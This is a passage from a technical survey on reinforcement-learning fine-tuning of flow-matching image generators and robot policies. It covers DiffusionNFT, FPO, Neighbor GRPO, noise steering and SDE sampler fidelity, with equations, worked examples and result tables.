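Pulling the mirror image towards a bad sample pushes the network itself away from it. If $u=v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}$, the average loss at a noisy point is $b^2\|u\|^2-4b\,u\cdot\Delta$ plus a constant, which is smallest when

$$v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}+\frac{2}{b}\,\Delta .$$

For example, suppose two images are equally likely to have produced a noisy point. The first has $r=0.9$ and the second has $r=0.3$. In one coordinate, their velocities are 1 and 0. Then $v_{\text{old}}=0.5$, $v^+=0.75$ and $v^-=0.125$, and both formulas give $\Delta=0.15$. With $b=1$ the optimum is 0.8, slightly beyond $v^+$. With $b=0.1$ it is 3.5, far outside the range between the two images' velocities.

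The optimum is exact, given unlimited data and a perfect network, but it is not always an improved model. Improvement is guaranteed when the optimum equals $v^+$, which requires $b=2\bar r(x_t)$ at every point. A fixed $b$ of 1 meets this condition only where $\bar r$ is one half. Zheng and colleagues found values near 1 stable and also used 0.1 for faster progress. The smaller value probably works because training stops far short of the optimum before the model generates a new batch. Choi and colleagues made only one update per batch in their runs of the method.

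### From raw rewards to signed weights

Most rewards are not probabilities, so DiffusionNFT converts a raw reward $R$ by comparing it with the average for the same prompt:

$$r=\frac12+\frac12\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{R-\text{mean}(R)}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

where $Z$ might be the standard deviation of all rewards. With $Z=0.25$, four images with raw rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get values of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. An image can be excellent and still count as mostly bad if the others in its group are better.

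This conversion connects the method to policy gradients. At the start of each round, when $v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}$, the gradient of an image's loss is

$$b\,(2r-1)\,\nabla_\theta\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2,$$

and $2r-1$ is just the clipped advantage. The first update therefore raises or lowers each image's ordinary training error according to its advantage.

It also suggests why learning only from good samples fails. Images from a ten-step sampler share small defects, and a loss with only positive weights trains the model to reproduce them. The next batch has the old defects and some new ones. With signed weights that average about zero, the updates towards any defect unrelated to the reward mostly cancel out.

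If bad samples had a negative weight, the model could lower the loss without limit by making its predictions for them worse. The mirror-image term avoids this because it is a squared error with a positive weight, so it has a minimum.

To keep training stable, Zheng and colleagues generate images with a moving average of past parameters. Using the newest parameters brought fast early progress followed by collapse, while an average that changed too slowly made learning very slow. They therefore start with an average that follows the newest parameters closely and make it change more slowly as training continues. They also found training more stable when the loss gave more weight to high noise levels, while weighting it by $1-t$ caused collapse. With these choices, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium went from 24% to 98% on GenEval without guidance.

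### Objections to training on sampling steps

Zheng and colleagues argue that methods like Flow-GRPO, which treat the steps of the reverse process as actions, restrict the choice of sampler. These methods must collect training data with a first-order SDE sampler, although ODE and higher-order samplers usually produce better images in the same number of steps. They also have to store the whole sampling path, whereas DiffusionNFT needs only the finished image and its reward.

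DiffusionNFT partly needs this freedom to choose a sampler, because it also uses the sampled images as training examples. Flow-GRPO only compares images, so it can learn from blurred ones. Zheng and colleagues found that DiffusionNFT got better results with data from ODE samplers than from SDE samplers, particularly with PickScore, which is sensitive to image noise.

Zheng and colleagues also object that reverse-process training can lose consistency with the forward process. A pretrained velocity field describes what happens when noise is gradually added to a particular distribution of images. This is why the ODE and SDE samplers are equivalent and a velocity can be converted into a score. A policy gradient only changes the means of some Gaussian steps to increase reward, and does not ensure that the steps stay consistent with adding noise to any set of images. They warn that the model could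 degenerate into a chain of Gaussians.

The concern is reasonable, but the policy gradient can still be correct for the sampler used in training. Zheng and colleagues themselves show that Flow-GRPO approximates reward backpropagation. If several images branch from the same noisy point, the update moves the velocity according to the fresh noise in each branch, weighted by that branch's advantage. On average, this change is proportional to the slope of the final reward. Consistency matters most when a developer trains with one sampler and deploys another.

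DiffusionNFT does not guarantee consistency either. Its loss has the same form as the pretraining loss, but with a fixed $b$ the optimum extrapolates beyond the old velocity by an amount that depends on the noisy point, similar to classifier-free guidance. The resulting velocity field may not correspond to any single distribution of images.

### The ELBO inside a policy gradient

Another approach keeps the policy gradient and replaces the log-probability with its lower bound, the ELBO. McAllister and colleagues' Flow Policy Optimization, or FPO, does this for control policies. For an action $a$, let $L_\theta(a)$ be the flow-matching loss averaged over a few random times and noises. FPO uses PPO's clipped objective with the ratio

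$$\hat\rho=\exp\big(L_{\text{old}}(a)-L_\theta(a)\big).$$

Both losses use the same timesteps and noise samples. If the new model denoises an action better than the old one, FPO treats that action as having become more likely.

With the right weighting of noise levels, the loss equals the negative ELBO plus a constant that cancels in the ratio. The ordinary velocity loss corresponds instead to an average ELBO over noisy copies of the action. Even with the right weighting and unlimited draws, the result is not the true probability ratio but

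$$\frac{p_\theta(a)}{p_{\text{old}}(a)}\cdot\frac{e^{D_{\text{old}}}}{e^{D_\theta}},$$

where $D$ is the gap between a model's log-likelihood and its ELBO. McAllister and colleagues point out that raising this quantity either makes the action more likely or tightens the bound, and both are useful. That argument covers good actions. For a bad action, training can lower the ratio merely by loosening the bound, as with rejected images in Diffusion-DPO.

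Using only a few draws also makes the estimated ratio too large on average, as noise in a log-density does. McAllister and colleagues argue that the gradient still points in the right direction. This holds exactly at the old parameters, where every ratio is 1. Once the parameters change, the same random draw affects both the ratio and the gradient it multiplies, so their product can be biased.

These errors didn't prevent FPO from working in simulation. McAllister and colleagues trained policies from scratch on ten control tasks, with five runs per task. FPO's average reward was 759 with eight draws per action and 692 with one. A carefully tuned Gaussian policy trained with PPO reached 668, and Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization, which treats denoising steps as actions, reached 653. The standard errors were between 45 and 84, so the differences are only suggestive. FPO was also sensitive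 to its clipping threshold. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 cut the average reward to 526.

They also trained a simulated humanoid to follow recorded human movements, and here the advantage was clearer. The table gives the share of movements that each policy followed successfully.

| Joints for which the policy received targets | Gaussian policy with PPO | Flow policy with FPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98.7% | 96.4% |
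| Root and hands | 46.5% | 70.6% |
| Root only | 29.8% | 54.3% |

When the policy is given a target only for the root of the body, many poses are plausible. A Gaussian policy has a single peak and tends to average between them, while a flow policy can represent several separate choices. In a small grid world with two goals, the flow policy learned to go to either goal from the same starting point.

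### Exact objectives, approximate likelihoods

FPO failed on images, but closely related methods succeeded. One is Advantage Weighted Matching, or AWM, which Choi and colleagues describe as GRPO with a ratio built from velocity errors at a single random time and noise:

$$\hat\rho=\exp\Big(\big\|v_{\text{old}}-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2-\big\|v_\theta-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2\Big).$$

This ratio is almost the same as FPO's with one draw. At the old parameters, its gradient points in the same direction as DiffusionNFT's if both methods use the same advantages and weight noise levels equally. Zheng and colleagues describe DiffusionNFT as likelihood-free, but the first update can be the same whether or not one derives it from a likelihood. After that, the methods differ because DiffusionNFT's loss contains a quadratic term that pulls the velocity back toward the old one, whereas AWM relies on the ratio.

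Choi and colleagues simplify the policy-gradient side. They call their basic objective the exact policy gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{sg}(\rho)\,A\,\log p_\theta(x_0)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\|p_{\text{ref}}),\qquad A=R-\text{mean}(R).$$

The symbol sg means the trainer treats the ratio as a constant when differentiating. By the log-derivative identity, this gives the same gradient as maximising $\rho A$. The objective has no clipping and does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing would give extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. Choi and colleagues also generate training images without guidance, because guided images come from a different distribution than the one whose likelihood they estimate. Omitting guidance also halves the number of network evaluations.

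Their preferred version adds a penalty for moving away from the previous round's model. If $p_k$ is the model after round $k$, an exact solution of the next round would be

$$p_{k+1}\propto\big(p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}\big)^{\eta/(1+\eta)}\;p_k^{\,1/(1+\eta)},$$

where $\eta$ controls the step size. Each round moves the log-probabilities part of the way towards the usual target, and repeated rounds converge to it. A third version fits the log of the ratio to the advantage by least squares and has the same solution. The final scores depended little on which version they used.

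These objectives are exact only if $p_\theta$ is known. In practice, Choi and colleagues replace $\log p_\theta$ with a weighted denoising error from one random draw, and approximate the KL penalty by an unweighted difference between velocities. The target also barely restrains the model. They usually set $\beta=0.001$, so for a reward between 0 and 1, the target multiplies the odds of a perfect image over a failed one by $e^{1000}$. Limited training presumably does more to keep the model near its starting point.

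Choi and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimator matters more than the objective. Their results support estimating the likelihood from finished images instead of sampling paths, but a more faithful estimate did not improve training. They compared three ways of weighting the velocity error: by $(1-t)/t$, which corresponds to the real ELBO for a straight path; equally at all times; and by a rule that divides the squared error by its own absolute size. The last two gave stable training and strong results, but the first did not. It puts the most weight on nearly clean images, as did the $1-t$ weighting that made DiffusionNFT collapse. The ELBO seems useful here mainly as a well-behaved training loss, and how closely it tracks the likelihood appears to matter less.

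### Conditioning a robot on estimated advantage

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) avoids both weighted losses and probability ratios. π\*0.6 is a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It takes camera images and a written instruction and generates continuous commands for a robot's joints and gripper by flow matching, so its action likelihoods have no closed form.

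The robot attempts a task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. They can also take control to correct mistakes. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. Comparing its predictions before and after a series of actions gives an estimated advantage for those actions. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the training example includes the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The model learns from all the data, good and bad, with its ordinary training loss. When the robot works on its own, it always receives the positive label.

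This method is closely related to DiffusionNFT. The distribution of actions given a positive label is exactly $p^+$ when $r$ is 1 or 0, and the model learns it through an extra input instead of discarding the negative examples. The training loss can be computed without a likelihood. The main approximations come from the estimated advantages and from how well the model learns to use the label. Amin and colleagues omit the label from 30% of training examples, so they can use classifier-free guidance to strengthen its effect, but too much guidance makes the robot's movements overly aggressive.

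In tests, the model controlled real robots that folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes. On espresso and varied laundry, adding the robot's own experience to the training data more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

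Human corrections contributed to some of these results, but two experiments used none. In one, two rounds of 300 unaided attempts raised throughput on T-shirts and shorts by 50%. In the other, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position that often led to mistakes. It succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

Amin and colleagues also compared their method with reward-weighted regression, using advantages as rewards, and with a version of PPO with an ELBO-based ratio like FPO's. All three learned from the same robot data. Weighted regression produced a fairly reliable but slow robot, and PPO needed such tight limits on its updates that it improved little. This comparison is good evidence for advantage conditioning when data are scarce and come from several policies. It is weaker evidence against FPO, because McAllister and colleagues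 tested FPO in simulators that could supply fresh actions for every update.

Advantage conditioning still needs variation in the robot's behaviour, because the labels can only distinguish between actions that the robot or a person has tried. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots find new solutions only through the policy's randomness and human corrections, which they consider adequate when the initial policy already behaves sensibly.

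## Keeping the sampler deterministic and randomising something else

A policy gradient needs random choices with computable probabilities, but those choices can happen outside the sampler. Neighbor GRPO keeps the ODE sampler and defines a probability over a small group of images the sampler has already made. Steering methods freeze the generator and train a small, separate policy to choose its starting noise.

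### SDE-based GRPO as contrastive learning

*Neighbor GRPO* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2025) starts by reinterpreting methods like Flow-GRPO as a form of contrastive learning, which trains a network to place some examples close together and others far apart. The log-probability of an SDE step depends on the squared distance between the sampled point and the step's mean, so making a well-rewarded sample more likely moves the mean towards it, and making a poor one less likely moves the mean away.

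He and colleagues then replace the mean with the point that the ODE sampler would reach, which they call the anchor. They argue that the difference between the two, the drift correction, hardly matters because it barely changes while the new parameters are close to the old ones. The correction's gradient is not negligible, but with Flow-GRPO's noise schedule it only multiplies the total gradient by 1.245 and leaves its direction unchanged, so the interpretation holds.

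On this view the noisy samples are just targets for the anchor, and targets don't have to come from an SDE.

### A softmax over neighbouring paths

Neighbor GRPO gets its targets by varying the starting noise. The trainer draws one noise $\epsilon^*$ and mixes it with fresh Gaussian noise $\delta^{(i)}$ to make a group of $G$ similar starting points:

$$\epsilon^{(i)}=\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\;\epsilon^*+\kappa\,\delta^{(i)} .$$

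The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how far apart the starting points are. The squares of the two coefficients add up to one, so each starting point is still a standard Gaussian draw. The ODE sampler turns each starting point into an image, and the images' rewards determine the GRPO advantages as usual.

The trainer now picks one path as the anchor, and a time $t$. From the recorded point just before $t$, it repeats a single deterministic step with the current parameters and arrives at $x_t^{\theta}$. This is the only point that depends on the parameters being trained. Candidate $i$, whose path is at $x_t^{(i)}$ at that time, then gets the probability

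$$\pi_\theta(i)=\frac{\exp\big(-\|x_t^{(i)}-x_t^{\theta}\|^2\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(-\|x_t^{(j)}-x_t^{\theta}\|^2\big)} .$$

He et al. call this a surrogate leaping policy. It describes a process in which a sample can leap from its own path to a neighbouring one, with nearer paths more likely. The leaps are imaginary and never happen in training or deployment. GRPO's clipped objective uses the ratio of new to old probabilities and sums the terms for all the candidates.

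The derivative of $\log\pi_\theta(i)$ with respect to the anchor point is $2\big(x_t^{(i)}-\sum_j\pi_\theta(j)\,x_t^{(j)}\big)$. The second term is the same for every candidate and the advantages sum to zero, so it cancels. At the old parameters, the gradient of the objective with respect to the anchor point is therefore

$$2\sum_i A_i\,x_t^{(i)} .$$

Suppose three candidates have values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 in one coordinate, and rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Their advantages are −1.02, −0.34 and 1.36, so the gradient is about 0.75 and the anchor moves up. This is true whichever candidate is the anchor, even the one at 0.8.

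Since every anchor gets the same push, a few are enough. Each anchor takes one forward and backward pass per training step, while SDE-based methods usually need one for every image in the group. As with DiffusionNFT, a high-order ODE solver can generate the images.

### Does the invented policy preserve the ODE's distribution?

He and colleagues state that the surrogate policy approximately preserves the ODE's marginal distribution. They imagine a sample jumping to a random nearby point, with Gaussian jumps of width $s$. As $s$ shrinks to zero, the jumps vanish, so the distribution stays the same. Approximating this process with the $G$ candidates and applying Bayes' rule gives the softmax above, but with each squared distance divided by $2s^2$.

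He and colleagues then leave out the $2s^2$, which amounts to setting $s$ to about 0.71. That is a large jump for samples whose coordinates vary by about 1. They justify it on the grounds that the distances between candidates are large anyway. With $\kappa=0.3$ and 65,536 numbers per image, the squared distance between two starting noises is about 11,800, so the chance of a jump between them is around $e^{-11{,}800}$.

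The claim is therefore correct, but only because the imaginary process selects the anchor itself on nearly every draw. For the same reason, an ordinary policy gradient for that process would be close to zero. Neighbor GRPO learns because its objective gives every candidate equal weight, however unlikely the process would be to select it.

We can better justify the update by treating it as an estimate of the reward's gradient, as Zheng and colleagues did for Flow-GRPO. Let $g$ be the gradient of the final reward with respect to the partly generated sample. If the candidates are close together, their rewards differ by roughly $g$ times the differences in their positions. The advantage-weighted sum is then, on average, proportional to $Cg$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the candidates at time $t$. Since $g^\top C g$ is never negative, a small step in this direction should not lower the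 reward. This argument requires outputs and rewards to vary, but it doesn't require likelihoods or leaping.

McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, use the same idea without defining a policy over candidates. They generate two images from the same starting noise, adding a little randomness during sampling, and multiply the difference between the images by the difference in reward. They then train the velocities at every step towards this product. This assumes that a change made early in sampling produces a similar change in the finished image. Neighbor GRPO doesn't need that assumption because it compares samples at the same time $t$.

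### Results on images

He and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev for 300 updates on 32 GPUs, with groups of 12 images and HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward as rewards. They compared their method with MixGRPO, which adds noise at only some of the sampling steps, and with a faster version called MixGRPO-Flash. None of these runs used the preference model UnifiedReward for training.

| Method | Sampling steps in training | Seconds per update | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
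|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.310 | 1.13 | 3.21 |
| MixGRPO | 25 | 238 | 0.366 | 1.60 | 3.26 |
| MixGRPO-Flash | 8 | 129 | 0.343 | 1.41 | 3.15 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 25 | 142 | 0.359 | 1.57 | 3.26 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 8 | 45 | 0.366 | 1.64 | 3.33 |

The clearest benefit is speed. With eight sampling steps, Neighbor GRPO matched or beat MixGRPO's scores in about a fifth of the time. MixGRPO-Flash also uses eight steps and trains on four of them, so most of the difference in speed between it and Neighbor GRPO probably comes from Neighbor GRPO's use of four anchors instead of all 12 images. The advantage in final reward is less certain. When He and colleagues trained on HPSv2.1 alone, Neighbor GRPO reached 0.379, the same as an SDE-based method called BranchGRPO. In a 46-person study, participants preferred Neighbor GRPO's images to those of two SDE-based methods in 72%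 and 61% of comparisons.

The perturbation strength $\kappa$ has the same trade-off as the spread in the threshold example. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, the score was 0.357 at $\kappa=0.1$, 0.375 at 0.3, 0.379 at 0.5 and 0.364 at 1, where the starting noises are independent. UnifiedReward was highest at 0.3 and lowest at 1. The drop in both scores at $\kappa=1$ fits the slope argument, which only works for candidates close together.

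Varying the whole starting noise causes a problem in image editing, where most of the picture should stay the same. In *Region-Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization for Flow-Based Image Editing*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted Neighbor GRPO to an editing version of FLUX. The edits matched their descriptions better, but the background's peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how well it was preserved, fell from 24.59 to 24.38 decibels. Changes in the background had affected the rewards and obscured which edits were good. Limiting most of the perturbation to the region being edited raised the ratio to 24.95 decibels and kept the improvement in the edits. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate does not give an exact density ratio.

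### Training a policy to choose the starting noise

Steering methods make the distribution of the starting noise trainable, so that it can contribute to a policy gradient. Let $G(s,w)$ be the output of a frozen generator for input $s$ and starting noise $w$, and let a small policy $\pi_\psi(w\mid s)$ replace the standard Gaussian. For a single output, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\psi J=\mathbb{E}\big[R\big(G(s,w)\big)\,\nabla_\psi\log\pi_\psi(w\mid s)\big].$$

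The generator appears only inside the reward, so training the small policy doesn't require the generator's likelihood or derivatives. The policy can be a Gaussian, whose log-probability takes almost no computation.

Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for robots in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* and called it diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL). A frozen diffusion or flow policy turns noise into movements, and DSRL treats that policy as part of the robot's environment. The noise becomes the action, which almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn to choose. Wagenmaker and colleagues mostly used actor-critic methods, in which the noise policy learns from the gradient of a critic. In the standard version of these methods, the likelihood is used only in a bonus that keeps the noise policy random.

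One version of DSRL uses the fact that many noises can lead to nearly the same movement. It trains one critic on the movements themselves, then trains a second to predict, from a noise, the value the first critic gives the resulting movement. Experience with one noise then applies to all the others that have the same effect. On one simulated task, this halved the practice needed. It also allows training on old recordings, which contain movements but no noises.

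A real robot arm that had learned from ten demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 attempts. After about 40 practice episodes with DSRL, it succeeded in 9 of 10. A standard method that learned movements directly from the same demonstrations and its own practice never succeeded. Wagenmaker and colleagues also used DSRL to steer π0, a general-purpose robot model with 3.3 billion parameters. After 80 episodes, it turned on a toaster in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 5. After 65 episodes, it put a spoon on a plate in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 15.

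The generator ran on a remote server, while the noise policy trained on a GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory. Training even small adapters for π0 takes at least 22.5 gigabytes. DSRL only has to send noise to the generator and receive its output, so a developer could in principle steer a proprietary model without seeing its weights.

π0's noise can contain up to 1,600 numbers, 32 for each of 50 consecutive movements, which makes it hard to learn a policy over all of them. Wagenmaker and colleagues choose 32 numbers and repeat them. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) objects that this looks unlike the independent noise the generator saw in training. Its own alternative is to search for a single good noise vector and use it in every situation, with no noise policy to train.

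In image generation, steering has brought much smaller gains. *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Miao, Poupart and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train a Gaussian noise policy for a frozen four-step generator, with a KL penalty for moving away from the standard Gaussian. On one set of test prompts, HPSv2 rose from 27.54 to 27.70 and PickScore from 21.89 to 22.00, although both were training rewards. The benefit shrank with more sampling steps.

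### Latent Policy Steering

DSRL's second critic is only a copy of the first, and Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, show that a copy can predict values well while its gradient points in the wrong direction. Their method, LPS, removes the copy. It uses a generator that turns noise into a movement in one step, so the gradient of the original critic $Q$ can pass straight through it. The noise policy $\pi_\phi$ learns to maximise

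$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[Q\big(s,\,G(s,\pi_\phi(s))\big)\Big].$$

LPS trains the generator only to imitate the demonstrations. The reward's gradient passes through the generator without changing it and trains a policy that chooses the starting noise. This noise policy returns a single noise vector for each situation, so LPS needs no likelihood and is a deterministic policy gradient applied to the starting noise.

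Without a restriction, the policy tends to choose ever larger noise vectors, unlike those the generator was trained on. In high dimensions, nearly all standard Gaussian draws of $d$ numbers have a length close to $\sqrt d$, so Im and colleagues restrict the policy to noise of exactly that length. On a simulated task with one cube, LPS succeeded 99% of the time with this restriction and never without it. DSRL limits each number in the noise to a fixed range for the same reason, and *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) reports that DSRL still becomes unstable when the limits are too loose.

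Im and colleagues tested LPS on a real robot, with 50 demonstrations per task and no practice. The table shows successes out of 20 attempts.

| Task | Same generator, unsteered | DSRL | LPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an eggplant in a bin | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| Pick up and place carrots | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| Plug in a bulb | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Refill a tape dispenser | 3 | 2 | 5 |

LPS succeeded in 45 of 80 attempts and DSRL in 28. The gap was much smaller in simulation, where they tied on three of five groups of tasks and LPS led by 2 and 8 percentage points on the other two. Im and colleagues also used their own version of DSRL and only recorded data, whereas DSRL's best results on real robots came from letting the robots practise.

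### What a frozen generator cannot reach

Steering can make a generator's rare outputs common, but it can't add outputs that the generator never produces. In the threshold example, suppose a frozen generator returns its starting noise $z$ unchanged. Random noise exceeds the threshold of 1 only 16% of the time, but a policy that always picks $z=1.5$ earns the reward every time. If the generator instead returned $0.9\tanh z$, its output would never exceed 0.9, so no choice of noise would earn the reward. Im and colleagues accept that steering cannot recover behaviour that the generator failed to learn, and Wagenmaker and colleagues know of no way to measure in advance how much a given generator can improve.

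For robots, this limit applies to each short burst of movement rather than to the whole task. On the simulated task scene-play, the frozen policy never succeeded, but DSRL learned from recorded data to succeed 88% of the time. The frozen policy could already produce each movement, and the noise policy learned to put the right ones in order. An image generator that starts from a single noise sample has no later choices to combine, which may partly explain its smaller gains. Recombining movements does not always work. On a simulated puzzle and a large maze, both the frozen policy and DSRL scored zero.

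Some researchers give the separate policy more to control. *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) adds a second policy that adjusts the frozen generator's internal representations. In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), a language model trained with GRPO writes the sampler's settings for each prompt, so the random choices are ordinary tokens with known probabilities. But *LoRN* (2026) notes that noise steering cannot directly teach a frozen model a missing skill. For that, a trainer has to change the generator's weights, as Neighbor GRPO does, or search for better weights by adding random noise to them.

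## What the added noise costs in fidelity

Policy-gradient methods for flow-matching models still usually start from the SDE samplers of Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, although Neighbor GRPO and noise steering keep the sampler deterministic. The SDE samplers match the ODE's marginal distributions only with infinitely small steps and a perfectly trained network, and practical training has neither. Giving every step a probability also limits the choice of solvers and makes it harder to tell how much each step contributed to the reward.

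### Noise left in the finished image

Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, noticed that images from the SDE sampler were visibly grainy. They traced the grain to the arithmetic of a single step. An ODE step of size $h$, from $t$ to $t'=t-h$, mixes the network's predicted clean image $\hat x_0$ and predicted noise $\hat x_1$ in the proportions that the network saw in training:

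$$x_{t'}=(1-t')\,\hat x_0+t'\,\hat x_1 .$$

In the same terms, the SDE step with fresh noise $z$ is

$$x_{t'}=(1-t')\,\hat x_0+\Big(t'-\frac{\sigma_t^2h}{2t}\Big)\hat x_1+\sigma_t\sqrt h\;z .$$

The fresh noise is independent of the predicted noise, so their variances add. The total variance of the noise is

$$t'^2+\frac{\sigma_t^2h^2}{t}+\Big(\frac{\sigma_t^2h}{2t}\Big)^2,$$

which is always more than the $t'^2$ that the schedule calls for. In the earlier worked example, a step from $t=0.5$ to $0.4$ with $\sigma_t=0.7$, the two coefficients are 0.351 and 0.221. Together they give a noise level of 0.415 instead of 0.4. The network assumes 0.4 at the next step, so its velocity is slightly wrong.

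The last step does the most obvious damage because it adds fresh noise to an image that should have none, and no later step can remove that noise. Its standard deviation under Flow-GRPO's schedule is about 0.07 with ten equal steps and about 0.02 with 40. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that 40-step SDE images looked the same as ODE images while ten-step ones did not.

Reward models are trained on clean images, so grain can distort their scores and change the ranking within a group, particularly if the reward depends on texture.

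### Preserving the noise level

Wang and Yu's remedy, Flow-CPS, borrows from DDIM, a sampler for diffusion models that can add any amount of noise at a step and still end at the right noise level. If the fresh noise has standard deviation $s$, the coefficient of the predicted noise should be $\sqrt{t'^2-s^2}$. In the example, this is 0.333, whereas the SDE step uses 0.351. The SDE's coefficient is a linear approximation to the square root, accurate only when steps are small.

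Flow-CPS sets the standard deviation of the added noise to $s=t'\sin(\eta\pi/2)$, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. The last step has $t'=0$, so it adds no noise, but it has no probability density either. Wang and Yu therefore drop the division by $2s^2$ from the Gaussian log-probability and use only the negative squared distance from the mean. Training failed to converge when they kept the division. Without it, the ratio in their objective is no longer the true probability ratio of the sampler's steps, and noisier steps get more weight.

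The table compares models trained with each sampler. The SDE results come from DanceGRPO for HPSv2 and from Flow-GRPO for the rest.

| Model and training reward | Before training | SDE sampler | Flow-CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, PickScore | 21.86 | 23.39 | 23.78 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 22.06 | 23.90 | 24.25 |
| FLUX.1, HPSv2 | 0.304 | 0.364 | 0.377 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text rendering | 57.9% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
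| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 63% | 97% | 97% |

Flow-CPS's clearest gains are on the two preference models. On GenEval, where an object detector supplies the reward, it learned faster but reached a similar final score. Wang and Yu acknowledge that a higher preference score doesn't necessarily mean a better picture, and that their optimised images often contain too much detail.

Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, independently arrived at the same kind of step. They set the fresh noise to $s=0.9\,t'\sqrt{1-t}$, which is small at both ends of sampling, partly because a disturbance early in sampling affects the finished image more. Their images were much cleaner than Flow-GRPO's, and the new step substantially improved training for both Flow-GRPO and their own method.

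### Is the right noise level enough?

Wang and Yu describe the SDE sampler as an approximation to their own sampler, while Savani and colleagues describe their step as an approximation to the SDE. In *PRECISE*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) side with the SDE and prove that a sampler can have the right noise level at every step and still produce the wrong distribution of images.

The prediction $\hat x_0$ is an average over all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, so it varies less than the images themselves. Suppose the data are standard normal and a sampler at $t=0.5$ replaces all of the predicted noise with fresh noise. The correct variance of the result is $0.25\times1+0.25=0.5$. But $\hat x_0$ has a variance of only 0.5 instead of 1, so the sampler produces a variance of $0.25\times0.5+0.25=0.375$.

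Smaller steps do not fix this in Flow-CPS, because it replaces a fixed share of the noise at each step, however short. At $\eta=0.7$, it replaces 79% of the noise variance. Wang and Yu also give a variant that adds less noise as the steps get smaller and approaches the SDE.

Zou and colleagues instead solve the SDE exactly over each step, on the assumption that $\hat x_0$ stays constant during the step. For the schedule $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ the result is

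$$x_{t'}=(1-t')\,\hat x_0+t'\rho\,\hat x_1+t'\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;z,\qquad \rho=\Big(\frac{t'(1-t)}{t(1-t')}\Big)^{a^2/2}.$$

This also preserves the noise level, but the share of fresh noise now depends on the length of the step. In the running example, with $a=0.7$, the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.170, compared with 0.221 in the ordinary SDE step. It is smaller because the drift partly removes the noise that enters early in the step.

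To check the approximation, Zou and colleagues simulated the SDE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 400 substeps inside each of ten steps. The average error of one PRECISE step was 0.048, compared with 0.485 for one ordinary SDE step. PRECISE's advantage was smallest near the end of sampling, where the predicted clean image changes almost as fast as the sample.

They then trained the same model with four samplers, using a combination of PickScore, HPSv2.1 and a measure of text-image agreement as the reward. ImageReward was not used in training.

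| Sampler | PickScore, 10 steps | ImageReward, 10 steps | PickScore, 30 steps | ImageReward, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 22.43 | 1.35 | 22.24 | 1.08 |
| Flow-GRPO | 23.24 | 1.63 | 23.23 | 1.53 |
| Flow-CPS | 23.67 | 1.61 | 23.29 | 1.54 |
| PRECISE | 23.75 | 1.62 | 23.42 | 1.55 |

Flow-CPS's lead over Flow-GRPO on PickScore shrinks from 0.43 with ten steps to 0.06 with 30. This is expected if large steps cause the problem, although the 30-step runs also had a third as many updates. On ImageReward, the last three samplers score nearly the same. Zou and colleagues ran each setting only once and used no human judges, so the small differences are uncertain. On FLUX.2 Klein, Flow-CPS finished slightly below Flow-GRPO on PickScore, and PRECISE finished above both.

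PRECISE's more consistent benefit is speed. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it matched the best earlier sampler on each training reward in 13% to 53% less time.

### How training separates the two samplers

A better step cannot remove the second loss of fidelity. The SDE's drift correction cancels the spreading effect of the noise only if the network's implied score matches the score of the samples' distribution. Pretraining makes this approximately true, but a policy gradient doesn't keep it true, as Zheng and colleagues objected when they proposed DiffusionNFT. After fine-tuning, samples from the SDE and the ODE can therefore receive different rewards even with infinitely small steps. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the reward gap.

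They calculate it exactly for a one-dimensional model. The data are standard normal, and the forward process adds noise until the variance is $1+T^2$. The reward is $-(x-1)^2$, so samples should move towards 1. Fine-tuning can change only one number, $c$, the point towards which the drift pulls each sample. If $u$ is the noise level, falling from $T$ to 0, then

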